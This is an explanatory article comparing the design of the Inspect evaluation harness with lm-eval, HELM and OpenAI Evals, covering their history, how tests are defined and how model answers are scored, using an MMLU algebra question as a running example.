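# The Inspect evaluation framework: its design goals and architecture compared with earlier harnesses

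## What an evaluation harness does and where these four came from

Inspect is an open-source Python framework for testing language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, built Inspect and released it in May 2024. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

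Inspect is an evaluation harness, a program that feeds test items to a model, collects the answers, scores them and records the results. Three older harnesses did the same work: the lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval) from the research group EleutherAI, Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), and the code repository OpenAI Evals.

### From a test item to a score

Inspect's tutorial includes a small dataset of security questions. One asks what attributes a developer should set on web cookies for strong security, and its reference answer is "secure samesite and httponly". The question and answer together form one sample, and the answer is the sample's target. The harness reads the sample from a file and wraps the question in a prompt, which here tells the model to answer in a few words, as if to another expert. It then sends the prompt to the model, either through a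 company's API (the interface by which one program calls another) or to a copy on a local machine.

After a model replies, the evaluation has to determine whether the answer is correct. A model might answer the cookie question with "HttpOnly, Secure, SameSite=Strict", which is correct but would fail a plain string comparison with the reference answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem: the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings agree are the models being tested. Evaluators work around it by making the question multiple choice, having a model grade the answer, or paying human experts. The Inspect tutorial uses a model to grade the cookie question.

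Once every sample has a score, the harness combines the scores into a metric such as accuracy. It also records the run, so that someone can later check which model answered, what settings it used, and what it wrote.

### Why researchers stopped writing a script for each benchmark

A benchmark is a published set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Its creators usually release some code written for the models they were using, so a lab that wants to run the benchmark on a new model has to adapt that code or write its own. Biderman and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because details get lost each time another group reimplements the test.

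Saving labour is reason enough to share code. Writing a separate script for each pairing of sixty benchmarks and twenty models would take 1,200 scripts. With an agreed interface, sixty benchmark definitions and twenty model connectors are enough. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, describe the alternative on the funding platform Manifund as running unmaintained research code from individual repositories.

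Getting even one benchmark right also takes time. Biderman and colleagues cite Deep Ganguli and others, who found in 2023 that BBQ, a supposedly simple test of social bias, required many tricky judgment calls. Popular benchmarks have quirks that a newcomer would miss. Every question in ARC, a set of school science questions, has four answer options except one, which has five. Three problems in HumanEval, a programming test, lack the example tests that all the others include.

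A model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, depends on how the results are averaged. The official script averages over questions, while some people average over subjects. Suppose a model gets 80% of 900 law questions and 50% of 100 physics questions. Averaging over questions gives 77%, while averaging over the two subjects gives 65%. On the real MMLU, the choice changes the score by several percentage points, and reports often omit the method.

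The wording of the prompt can matter far more than that. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on the harder part of ARC with two common prompt styles. The "cloze" style leaves the list of options out of the prompt, and the harness checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The other style, which MMLU made popular, lists the options with letters, and the model picks a letter.

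| Model | Cloze prompt | Lettered options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The margins of error are under three points, so most of these gaps are real. Random guessing scores about 25%. Falcon-7B trails Llama-2-7B by 3 points under one prompt and by 17 under the other. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 72.4% to 26.5% with lettered prompts because it failed to follow the answer format. EleutherAI had trained that model on its own dataset, the Pile. Biderman and colleagues write that if lettered prompts had been customary at the time, they could easily have concluded that the dataset was garbage and wasted a lot of staff and computer time fixing the wrong thing. These models date from 2022 and 2023. The swings may well be smaller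 for current models, which have had much more training in following a requested format.

A shared harness settles such choices for everyone who uses it, but different harnesses can settle them differently. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison of the original MMLU code with the HELM and lm-eval implementations. The three gave widely different scores and ranked the models in different orders. So a claim that a model "scored 70% on MMLU" is incomplete without the name of the harness.

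It should name the version as well, since harnesses have bugs. The release notes for version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list many corrections. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a clean-up rule had been corrupting any answer text with brackets in it. The function for computing a median had been returning an arbitrary element of the list. Errors in a shared harness, and their fixes, reach all of its users at once.

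### The three older projects

EleutherAI, an open research collective that trains and publishes language models, started lm-eval to compare results with the 2020 paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, according to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* page. By 2024 the developers had three years of experience with the tool, researchers had used it in hundreds of papers, and the model-hosting company Hugging Face was using it to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. It includes more than 60 academic benchmarks. A software catalogue at the engineering college VIPS lists its licence as MIT, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code.

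Biderman and colleagues call lm-eval an orchestration library, meant to run any benchmark on any model reliably. They deliberately take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they have firm views on how to run each one and provide default settings for it. To choose these settings, they first follow any procedure that the people who train models agree on. If there is none, they look for a clear official implementation, then for common practice among evaluators, and finally use their own preference among the common versions.

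They put the trainers first for practical reasons. Trainers are hard to influence, and many do not let outsiders run their models, so anyone who wants a comparable number has to copy their set-up. This is somewhat at odds with another complaint in the same paper, that the field lets model developers evaluate their own models. An lm-eval default is good for comparing a new model with published figures, but it may not be a good way to find out what the model can do. People can also tune models to the defaults. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to fit the exact answer format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to the separators in particular versions of lm-eval.

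The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford built HELM, and Percy Liang and colleagues described it in a 2023 journal paper. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page states the aim as holistic, reproducible and transparent evaluation. "Holistic" means measuring many qualities of many models under one standard. HELM reports efficiency, bias and toxicity alongside accuracy, keeps its datasets in a standard format, and reaches models from different companies through one interface. CRFM publishes the results on its own leaderboards, including specialised ones for fields such as medicine and finance. Biderman and colleagues class HELM among the libraries that prescribe specific benchmarks, which seems fair because the selection of tests is a large part of what HELM offers. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as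 MIT.

OpenAI released OpenAI Evals on 14 March 2023, the same day as its GPT-4 model (Fortune, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that day that the purpose was to let anyone help improve the company's models. The company called this a "crowdsourcing approach" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2023). OpenAI also used the software internally to find shortcomings and catch regressions, meaning abilities that get worse from one version to the next.

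The core of the repository is a registry, a shared collection of tests to which outsiders can propose additions. According to the project's README, contributors who follow an existing template need only supply a data file and a settings file, with no programming. OpenAI does not accept submissions with custom code, though users can write their own code for private use and keep private tests on their own data. Contributors agree to put their tests under the MIT licence, and OpenAI reserves the right to use the data to improve its products. Its staff look at the submissions when they consider improvements to upcoming models.

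That arrangement suits a company that wants to know where its product fails, but it would suit an outside examiner much less, because a test loses much of its value once the model's developer can use it to improve the model.

### What Inspect's makers set out to do

The software index Ecosyste.ms dates Inspect's code repository to 14 November 2023, the same month as the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still building its staff. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible government department had employed one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. In April 2024 it had tested publicly available models on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of their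 safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously.

JJ Allaire, who founded RStudio, a company whose tools are standard among statisticians, led the development of Inspect. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, says Allaire worked on it during a sabbatical at AISI. The institute released the framework on 10 May 2024 under the MIT licence.

The first public statements about Inspect's purpose are mostly about sharing. Hogarth argued in the UK government's press release for the launch, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), that successful collaboration on safety testing requires a shared and accessible approach. He hoped that other countries' institutes, research organisations and universities would build on Inspect, and named the open-source projects GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo as inspiration. The first two come from EleutherAI,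 which also makes lm-eval.

Allaire (2024), in *Case study*, says the main purpose is to provide technical infrastructure on which researchers, safety organisations, governments and model developers can work together. Allaire also argues that open code builds trust, because independent researchers can review the methods and policymakers then have more reason to believe the results. This holds for the framework but only partly for what AISI runs on it, since outsiders can check how Inspect counts and records results but can't see every test. Husain's notes, for example, mention an internal AISI package of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

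Allaire explained the technical goals more clearly in a 2025 guest lecture, on which Husain's notes are based. Inspect was meant to make evaluations more reproducible, especially large ones on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. It would supply common tools and a simple entry point, so that a single command could run almost any benchmark. It was also meant to help people build their own tests for a particular field.

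The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation emphasizes composable building blocks, parts that an evaluator can write once and reuse in other tests. It opens with two examples that show the range of tests Inspect can run. The first is SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Inspect sends each question once to the model being tested, and a model grades the reply. The second is a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise where the model must find a hidden piece of text on a computer. The model works as an agent, repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result before choosing the next. It can run commands inside an isolated container and has up to three attempts to submit the flag.

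These two involve very different work for a model, but Inspect defines both as a task, which combines a dataset, a solver (the part that produces the answer) and a scorer. Both definitions fit in about twenty lines of Python, and `inspect eval` starts either one. To get from the first to the second, the evaluator replaces all three parts and adds a container.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was already interested in agents when it launched Inspect. The launch announcement in May 2024 listed autonomous capabilities among the things Inspect could test. Later that month Hogarth called agents a big topic inside AISI, and reported that its own agents ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The plainest statement that agents were a design goal came in June 2026, when *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* described a framework built to make evaluations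 reproducible, comparable across providers and able to handle agentic tasks.

### Where the projects stand at the end of 2026

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the code and leaderboards stay online, and volunteers maintain them as time allows. They won't add features to the software or new evaluations to the leaderboards, but they still accept fixes for serious bugs and will add a model or test to the code if it is widely used or otherwise notable. The maintainers expect the core to keep working for a long time. They are less sure about the parts that depend on other companies' APIs, which can change without warning, and they advise users to check that a test still runs properly before relying on it. The policy mentions the maintainers' lack of time but no fault in the design, so the move to maintenance mode is weak evidence about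 whether HELM's approach was good.

OpenAI has two products with nearly the same name, and only the later one, the hosted Evals platform, has an official end date. As OpenAI describes it, developers used the platform through its website and API to specify a task, run it on test inputs and analyse the results, without installing a harness. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced the platform's retirement on 3 June 2026, made existing tests read-only from 31 October and set the shutdown for 30 November. OpenAI (2026) recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing AI applications.

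The OpenAI Evals repository from 2023 is not part of that shutdown, but it seems to be dormant. An Ecosyste.ms snapshot from May 2025 showed that the code had last changed on 18 December 2024, and that the README began by directing readers to the hosted platform that OpenAI has since retired. Star History's *openai/evals* page showed no changes in the week before 22 November 2026. There may have been some activity in the year and a half between those two records. The project had 19,800 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, by that November.

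Work on lm-eval continues. Version 0.4.12, from 11 May 2026, added several ways to run models, as well as new benchmarks, including one for texts longer than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). EleutherAI published version 0.4.13, the latest on the Python Package Index (the standard source for Python software), on 31 August 2026.

Inspect is developing faster, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now works on it with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. More than 240 people had contributed to the main repository by June 2026, and the companion collection holds over 200 ready-made evaluations. The package page for AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, still classes the software as beta, more than two years after its launch.

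## How a test is written down

The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* guide contains an MMLU question short enough to follow through all four harnesses. It asks for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q, with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. EvalScope, another evaluation harness, classifies the question as abstract algebra.

Q is the set of rational numbers, meaning whole numbers and fractions. The extension is the smallest number system that contains them and the three roots, and its degree is how many rational numbers it takes to specify one member. Since √18 equals 3√2, including it doesn't enlarge the system. Every member has the form a + b√2 + c√3 + d√6, so the degree is 4, which is option B.

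In the guide's data file, `mmlu.csv`, this question is one row of a table with six columns: `Question`, `A`, `B`, `C`, `D` and `Answer`. Before a harness can run it, someone has to specify which column holds the question, how the options appear in the prompt, and how to score the reply.

### Inspect: a Python function that returns a task

Inspect turns each row into a `Sample`. The UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets* guide lists these fields:

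| Field | Contents | Value for the algebra question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `input` | A prompt, or a list of chat messages | The text of the question |
| `choices` | The answer options, without letters | 0, 4, 2, 6 |
| `target` | The right answer, or guidance for a model that grades | B |
| `id` | A unique label | 1, which Inspect assigns |
| `metadata` | Any other facts about the item | Empty, or the subject |
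| `sandbox` | The type of isolated container the item needs | Empty |
| `files` | Files to copy into the container | Empty |
| `setup` | A script to run inside the container | Empty |

Only `input` is required. A hacking exercise also needs the last three fields, which an exam question can omit. For example, the exercise's `files` field might place a file called `flag.txt` in the container for the model to find, and its `setup` script can run for up to five minutes to prepare the container. These fields are set for each sample, so each exercise in a dataset can have its own environment.

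A complete Inspect test for the table needs about a dozen lines, not counting imports:

```python
def to_sample(row):
    return Sample(
        input=row["Question"],
        choices=[row["A"], row["B"], row["C"], row["D"]],
        target=row["Answer"],
    )

@task
def algebra(cot=False):
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("mmlu.csv", sample_fields=to_sample),
        solver=multiple_choice(cot=cot),
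        scorer=choice(),
    )
```

The function `to_sample` maps a raw record to a sample. If only the column names are wrong, the evaluator can instead supply a `FieldSpec`, a list of which column goes with which field. A function is necessary when the data itself has to change. For example, HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stores the correct answer as a number, but Inspect expects a letter. Inspect can also shuffle the options as it loads them. If the correct option moves from second to fourth place, Inspect changes the target from B to D.

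The second function returns the `Task`. The line `@task` above it is a Python decorator that registers the function with Inspect so that `inspect eval` can find it by name.

The function's arguments become the task's parameters. In this example, `cot` controls whether the model reasons step by step before it answers. It is off by default, and adding `-T cot=true` to the command turns it on without any change to the file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* guide also uses parameters to switch between system prompts and grading models.

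An evaluator can alter somebody else's task with `task_with()`, which replaces chosen parts, such as the solver or the container, and keeps the rest. The function modifies the original task object, so making two variants requires creating the task twice.

A test's author can share it by putting it in an ordinary Python package. The package needs a small file, `_registry.py`, that imports the tasks, and an entry in its settings that points to that file. Anyone who installs the package can run the test by name, as in `inspect eval inspect_evals/gaia`. Installing the package also installs any other software the test needs. An organisation can package its private tests in the same way.

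### lm-eval: a settings file with a prompt template

In lm-eval the usual form of a test is a YAML file, a plain-text list of names and values. EleutherAI's *Your First Task* goes through the fields one by one. For the same table, the file could look like this:

```yaml
task: algebra
dataset_path: csv
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    test: mmlu.csv
test_split: test
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "{{Question}}\nA. {{A}}\nB. {{B}}\nC. {{C}}\nD. {{D}}\nAnswer:"
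doc_to_choice: ["A", "B", "C", "D"]
doc_to_target: Answer
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The `doc_to_text` field contains the prompt, written in a template language called Jinja2. Double braces mark where lm-eval inserts a value from the row, and `\n` starts a new line. For the algebra question, the resulting prompt is the question, then "A. 0", "B. 4", "C. 2" and "D. 6" on separate lines, then "Answer:". The other two `doc_to` fields supply the possible answers and the correct one.

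By default, lm-eval inserts a space between the prompt and the answer, so a template that also ends with a space produces two. Authors can check for such mistakes with the `--write_out` option, which prints finished prompts.

A task file can include another file and override only what differs. This avoids the errors that could come from copying the template into a separate file for every MMLU subject. The example for anatomy has three lines, which give the shared file, the task's name and the subject. EleutherAI asks authors to raise the version number whenever a change would break comparison with older results, and to describe the change in the task's README.

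### HELM: a specification built by code

HELM stores the question without answer letters. According to Stanford CRFM's *Schemas* page, the question becomes an `Instance` with an input and four references, "0", "4", "2" and "6". The reference "4" is tagged as correct.

Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure* describes the parts that handle this instance. A scenario is a Python class that downloads the dataset and returns its instances. An adapter turns each instance into a request to the model, with a chosen temperature (how random the model's output is) and number of worked examples. The adapter also records which letter stands for which reference, so HELM can trace a reply of "B" back to "4". A metric computes statistics such as accuracy from the replies.

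The run specification, or `RunSpec`, combines a scenario specification, an adapter specification and one or more metric specifications. Each scenario or metric specification consists of the name of a Python class and the arguments to pass to it. Stanford CRFM warns that its *Code Structure* page is out of date, but its tutorial lists the same three parts for the `run_spec.json` file that HELM saves with each run.

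A run specification can also make HELM test altered copies of the items. One built-in alteration replaces each space in the text with several, which shows whether a model's score depends on tidy formatting. HELM can't apply one alteration on top of another.

People seldom write a run specification by hand. They type a short run entry, such as `mmlu:subject=abstract_algebra,model=openai/gpt2` for the algebra questions. The word `mmlu` selects a Python function that builds the specification for the chosen subject. The `model` value is then added, and a wildcard there produces a separate specification for each matching model.

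The right entry can be hard to find. Stanford CRFM's *Run Entries* advises users to look up the functions and their arguments in the source code, and the function names don't always match the benchmark names. For instance, the entry for OpenBookQA begins with `commonsense`.

Adding a benchmark to HELM means writing a scenario class and a function that builds the run specification, both in Python. Stanford CRFM's *Adding New Scenarios* recommends starting from a ready-made example, and there is one for multiple-choice questions. The new code can be kept in the user's own folder, outside HELM.

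### OpenAI Evals: a data file and a registry entry

A basic OpenAI Evals test keeps its data in a JSONL file, with one record per line. The record for the algebra question has an `input`, which holds the prompt as a list of chat messages, and an `ideal` answer, "B". The test's author has to write the lettered options into the prompt.

The settings file is a YAML entry in the registry. Spice AI, a software company, keeps a copy of OpenAI's instructions, and an entry that follows them would look like this:

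```yaml
algebra:
  id: algebra.dev.v0
  description: Questions on field extensions
  metrics: [accuracy]
algebra.dev.v0:
  class: evals.elsuite.basic.match:Match
  args:
    samples_jsonl: algebra/samples.jsonl
```

`Match`, one of the standard templates, compares the model's reply with the ideal answer. The plain name `algebra` points to a numbered version, so a maintainer can add a new version and redirect the name to it while the old version stays available.

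This format puts the prompt inside the data, so an OpenAI Evals user who wants to try a different prompt style has to regenerate every line of the data file, while an lm-eval user edits one template. But a reviewer can open the file and read the exact prompt for each question without filling in a template. OpenAI's instructions also rule out contributions whose data is stored at a cloud address, so the prompts are in the repository.

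### Configuration or code

Outsiders often could not see how model developers had run a test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, while outside researchers got 65.22%. CRFM complains that many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them, and did not use open-source frameworks. This doesn't establish that prompts caused the Gemini gap, but it shows why a readable test definition is useful. All four harnesses provide one, though some are harder to read than others.

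A configuration file is the easiest to check. If someone changes "Answer:" to "The answer is:" in the lm-eval file above, only one line differs between the two versions. A researcher can print the file in an appendix, and a reader needs little programming knowledge to follow it.

The drawback is that the author can only use fields that the developers foresaw. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* allows four types of request. Three measure how probable the model finds some text, and the fourth has the model write until it reaches a stopping point. The schema has no field for a tool or a container, so the hacking exercise from Inspect's documentation cannot be written in a plain lm-eval file.

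lm-eval gets around such limits with hooks. A value such as `!function utils.clean` in the YAML file makes lm-eval call a Python function from the same folder. Hooks can clean the data, build the prompt, pick the target or the choices, and compute or combine scores. An auditor who finds a hook can therefore no longer rely on the YAML file alone. If hooks are not enough, the task's author can write the whole task as a Python class.

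Templates can also contain program logic. In lm-eval 0.4, the documented way to letter the options of a standard multiple-choice test is to put a loop inside the prompt text. Version 0.5 replaces this with named formats, according to EleutherAI's *Migration Guide*. The task author states which columns hold the question, options and answer, then adds `formats: mcqa`, and lm-eval builds the prompt. Old task files still work.

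Formats make task files shorter and remove a source of mistakes. They also move the prompt's wording from the task file into lm-eval, so a reader needs to know which version of lm-eval produced a result. According to EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats*, users can switch formats from the command line by adding `@cloze` or `@generate` to a task's name. Published results should include that suffix, given how much the same choice changed the ARC scores.

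OpenAI Evals has the strictest rules for contributions. OpenAI rejects contributions with custom code, so its reviewers only have to read data and settings. Contributors can still submit their own instructions for a model that grades answers, since those fit in YAML. To test chains of prompts or agents with tools, users can substitute their own program for the model through an interface called the Completion Function Protocol. The test itself stays simple, but the score may then depend largely on a program that the registry entry does not contain.

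In HELM, Python functions build the run specification, which HELM then saves as configuration data that people can read and compare. The Stanford CRFM (2024) release of MMLU results includes a 1.5-megabyte file of run specifications. CRFM also publishes the lists of run entries behind its leaderboards, and its *Reproducing Leaderboards* explains how to rerun them.

This is a good compromise for auditing, but a run specification only names the scenario class and doesn't include its code. If somebody fixes a bug in how the MMLU class reads its data, the specification can stay the same. An auditor therefore also needs either the version of HELM or the items and requests, which HELM typically writes to its output files, according to its *Evaluation Run Lifecycle* documentation.

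HELM also shows that writing tests in code does not by itself make a harness flexible. Its documentation lists two common language tasks as unsupported: named entity recognition (picking out names of people and places) and classification with several labels per item. Users can write their own adapters and metrics for unlisted tasks, but CRFM offers little support for this.

Inspect relies most heavily on code, since a solver can run any Python. The drawback is that a task's code may not show the prompt. The short example above contains none, because `multiple_choice()` supplies it from inside Inspect. Readers can't tell from that code that the model must reply with only "ANSWER:" and a letter, so the UK AI Security Institute's *MMLU* page prints an example. Authors can put their own template in the task, which would be better practice for a test that others will cite.

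Running a stranger's code also carries a security risk. Some Hugging Face datasets include scripts that run on the user's machine, and Inspect loads these datasets only if the user sets `trust=True`. However, Inspect task files, like lm-eval's hooks, are ordinary Python code that runs with the user's own permissions.

An Inspect task's settings can come from four places, which also makes the auditor's job harder. From lowest to highest priority, these are the task definition, `task_with()`, environment variables, and the command line or the `eval()` function. If the algebra task sets the temperature to 0.5 and a settings file called `.env` sets it to 0, Inspect uses 0 unless the command gives another value. Inspect looks for `.env` in the current folder and then in the folders above, so a forgotten file could change a result even if the task and the command stay the same.

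Inspect addresses this mainly with a run configuration file. With `--run-config`, a single YAML file can specify the task and its parameters, the model, the grading model, the solver, the temperature and limits such as the number of questions. The command `inspect log export-config` creates such a file from the log of a finished run, with the settings Inspect actually used. An auditor who has the log can therefore recover the temperature without searching for other settings files.

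Every section of the file is optional, so researchers can publish a "paper config" that fixes the settings from their paper but leaves out the model. Others can then run the same test on a new model. EleutherAI's *Configuration Files* describes a similar file for lm-eval that records the model, tasks, random seeds and number of worked examples. It recommends storing the file with the results.

The dataset, scorer and metrics of an Inspect test are harder to change at run time, because the command line has no general option for replacing them. Someone who runs a published task can choose a subset of the questions, but has to write Python to change how Inspect marks them, unless the task's author has made the scorer a parameter. This gives readers a little more reason to trust that two results under the same task name are comparable.

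The run configuration file has the same weakness as HELM's run specification. It identifies the task by name, but the test itself is defined in Python, so the file needs to be shared with the exact version of the code.

A question like the algebra one doesn't need all this, because a settings file can express the whole test. lm-eval's version is also easier to audit because the prompt is in the file itself. Inspect now has a similar option, which builds a task from an `eval.yaml` file included in a Hugging Face dataset. The file lists the columns, solvers and scorer, so the author doesn't have to write any Python. Users can add a commit hash, which identifies one exact revision, to the dataset's name so that later edits don't affect their results.

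## How the model's answer is produced

The correct answer to the question about the degree of Q(√2, √3, √18) is 4, which the data file lists as option B. A harness can get a model's answer in two ways. It can measure the probability the model assigns to each option and take the highest, without the model writing anything, or it can have the model write a reply and look for the answer there. lm-eval and HELM do both. OpenAI Evals and Inspect rely mainly on written replies, and Inspect gives the evaluator the most control over what happens before the final reply.

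### lm-eval: comparing the probabilities of the options

Given any text, a language model assigns each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.2 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

With long answers these products become tiny, so programs add logarithms instead. Biderman and colleagues define the log-likelihood of an answer y, made of m tokens, after a prompt x:

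log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to m

For the two-token answer, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1. The values are negative, so a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

To calculate the sum, lm-eval joins the prompt and one option into a single text and runs the model over it once. That run gives the model's predictions at every position, so lm-eval can look up the probability of each token in the option, given everything before it. It repeats this for the other options and picks the one with the highest sum.

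The lm-eval file for the algebra question lists the letters A to D as the options to compare. A letter is usually one token, so a single run over the prompt, which ends in "Answer:", gives the probabilities of all four. If B has the highest of the four, lm-eval marks the model correct, even if the model was more likely to continue with "The" than with any of the letters.

Options of different lengths cause a problem, because each extra token makes the sum more negative. Take the question "What gives a leaf the energy to make sugar?" and two possible answers, with made-up numbers:

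| Option | Length in bytes | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water | 5 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| rays of sunlight | 16 | −9.6 | −0.6 |

"Water" wins on the raw sum, and the model finds it about 270 times as probable. But dividing by length makes "rays of sunlight" the winner:

normalised score = log P(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

lm-eval calls accuracy on the raw sums `acc` and accuracy on the per-byte scores `acc_norm`. One run of one model can therefore produce two different accuracies, and a published figure should say which it is. Some researchers divide by the number of tokens instead, but models split text into tokens differently, so that score depends on the model's vocabulary as well as on the answer.

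lm-eval also offers a correction for answers that are common phrases in any context. It subtracts the option's log-likelihood after a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:" alone, from its log-likelihood after the question. If "water" scores −4.5 without the question and "rays of sunlight" scores −14.0, the differences are 0.5 and 4.4. The question made the sunlight answer much more likely and hardly changed the other. Biderman and colleagues call this method nonstandard, though the GPT-3 paper used it for some tests.

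In lm-eval's settings, the `multiple_choice` request type compares options in this way. The `loglikelihood` type does the same calculation for a single piece of text.

A third type, `loglikelihood_rolling`, measures how well a model predicts a whole document. The usual summary is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity per token also depends on how the model splits text, so lm-eval reports perplexity per word and per byte too. It cuts documents that are too long for the model into separate chunks. This saves computing time but makes the first tokens of each chunk harder to predict, because the model sees little text before them. Models that can read longer chunks therefore have an advantage.

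For written replies, lm-eval uses a fourth type, `generate_until`, and then extracts an answer from the text.

Biderman and colleagues think that comparing probabilities suits small models and "base" models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. A base model may give the correct answer the highest probability of the options, but respond to the question by writing another exam question. Having the model write a reply is closer to how people use chatbots, and it is often the only option with commercial models because many companies' APIs don't return the necessary probabilities.

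Another drawback, which matters more for recent models, is that the model cannot write out its reasoning before it answers. In the algebra file, lm-eval reads the probabilities immediately after "Answer:", so the model cannot first work out that √18 equals 3√2. The resulting score is a poor measure of a model that normally reasons at length.

### HELM: turning each item into fixed requests

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the original HELM paper, calls this stage adaptation and defines it as the procedure that turns a language model, together with some training examples, into a system that can make predictions on new items. Adaptation could include further training, but HELM uses prompting. HELM treats the model as a black box that takes a prompt and settings such as temperature, and returns text and log-probabilities.

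HELM can adapt a multiple-choice item in three ways:

- The joint method lists all the options in one prompt, as in an exam. The model replies with a letter, so the algebra question needs one request.
- The separate method leaves out the list and makes one request per option, then compares the probabilities. The algebra question needs four.
- The separate-calibrated method adds a calibration request for each option, to correct for how probable its wording is anyway. This is much like lm-eval's correction with a neutral prompt, and it brings the total to eight.

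The choice between these methods can decide whether a model scores near the top or close to chance. OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022, got 79.1% on HellaSwag with the separate method, among the most accurate in the study. With the joint method it got 30.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The joint prompt also contained five worked examples and the separate prompts had none, so the method may not account for the whole gap. The best method also differed between models. The paper calls this a fundamental challenge to the idea of standardising evaluation fairly, since any single method will favour some models over others.

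HELM's adapter prepares all the requests before any are sent. According to Stanford CRFM, it then passes the complete set to the executor, which sends each request and stores the result. An auditor can therefore check a run easily by reading every prompt in advance. Stanford CRFM's data format also records which set of worked examples each request used, so an evaluator can repeat a test with different examples and see how much the score changes.

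The same design makes conversations awkward, because every request is created before the first reply arrives and so can't include an earlier reply. An evaluator who wants a model to check its own algebra would have to put that logic elsewhere, for instance in a program that HELM treats as the model.

### OpenAI Evals: completion functions, then solvers

OpenAI Evals was designed to accept such programs. OpenAI's *The Completion Function Protocol* describes the basic interface as a function that takes a prompt and returns a list of texts, usually one. The prompt can be plain text or a list of chat messages. For the algebra question, the function receives the messages in the data file and might return a list containing only "B".

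Writing a completion function takes little work. The blog Thought Eddies (2024) presents one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in about 30 lines of Python. A few of those lines move the system prompt (the general instructions that come before a conversation) to where Anthropic's API expects it. With this function, the harness could run existing tests on a competitor's model. A completion function could also call a model five times and return the most common answer, without any change to the test.

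The weakness was that completion functions encouraged prompts that favoured one kind of system over others, as OpenAI's developers explain in documentation quoted by Thought Eddies. For example, someone who writes a data file for chat models might end the algebra question with "Reply with only the letter". That works for a plain chat model, but it interferes with a program that has the model reason first, and a base model may ignore it.

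By March 2024 they were moving to what they called solvers. The test would state the problem neutrally, and the solver would contain everything specific to a model or a strategy. For the algebra question, the test would supply the question and the options. One solver might add a request to reason step by step, and another, for base models, might add a few solved examples.

Inspect took the idea of solvers and task states from OpenAI Evals. A July 2024 version of the Inspect guide, by the UK AI Security Institute, credits OpenAI Evals with introducing both and describes Inspect's solvers as "an evolution of this core design". The current guide no longer has that passage.

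### Inspect: solvers that change a task state

Inspect creates a task state for each sample, and solvers read and change it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.solver* reference lists more than twenty fields, of which these matter most here:

| Field | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| `input` | The sample's original input, which solvers should not change |
| `messages` | The conversation so far |
| `output` | The model's latest reply, or a final answer that a solver has set |
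| `choices` | The options, for multiple-choice questions |
| `tools` | The tools the model can use |
| `store` | Data that solvers share with each other |
| `target` | The right answer |
| `completed` | Whether to skip the remaining solvers |

A solver is a Python function that takes a task state and returns one:

```python
async def solve(state: TaskState, generate: Generate) -> TaskState:
    # change the state, and call the model if necessary
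    return state
```

An Inspect solver returns the same kind of object it receives, so any solver can follow any other, whereas an OpenAI completion function takes a prompt and returns text. A solver's second argument, `generate`, is a function that calls the model, adds the reply to `messages` and puts it in `output`. Solvers that only edit the prompt don't use it.

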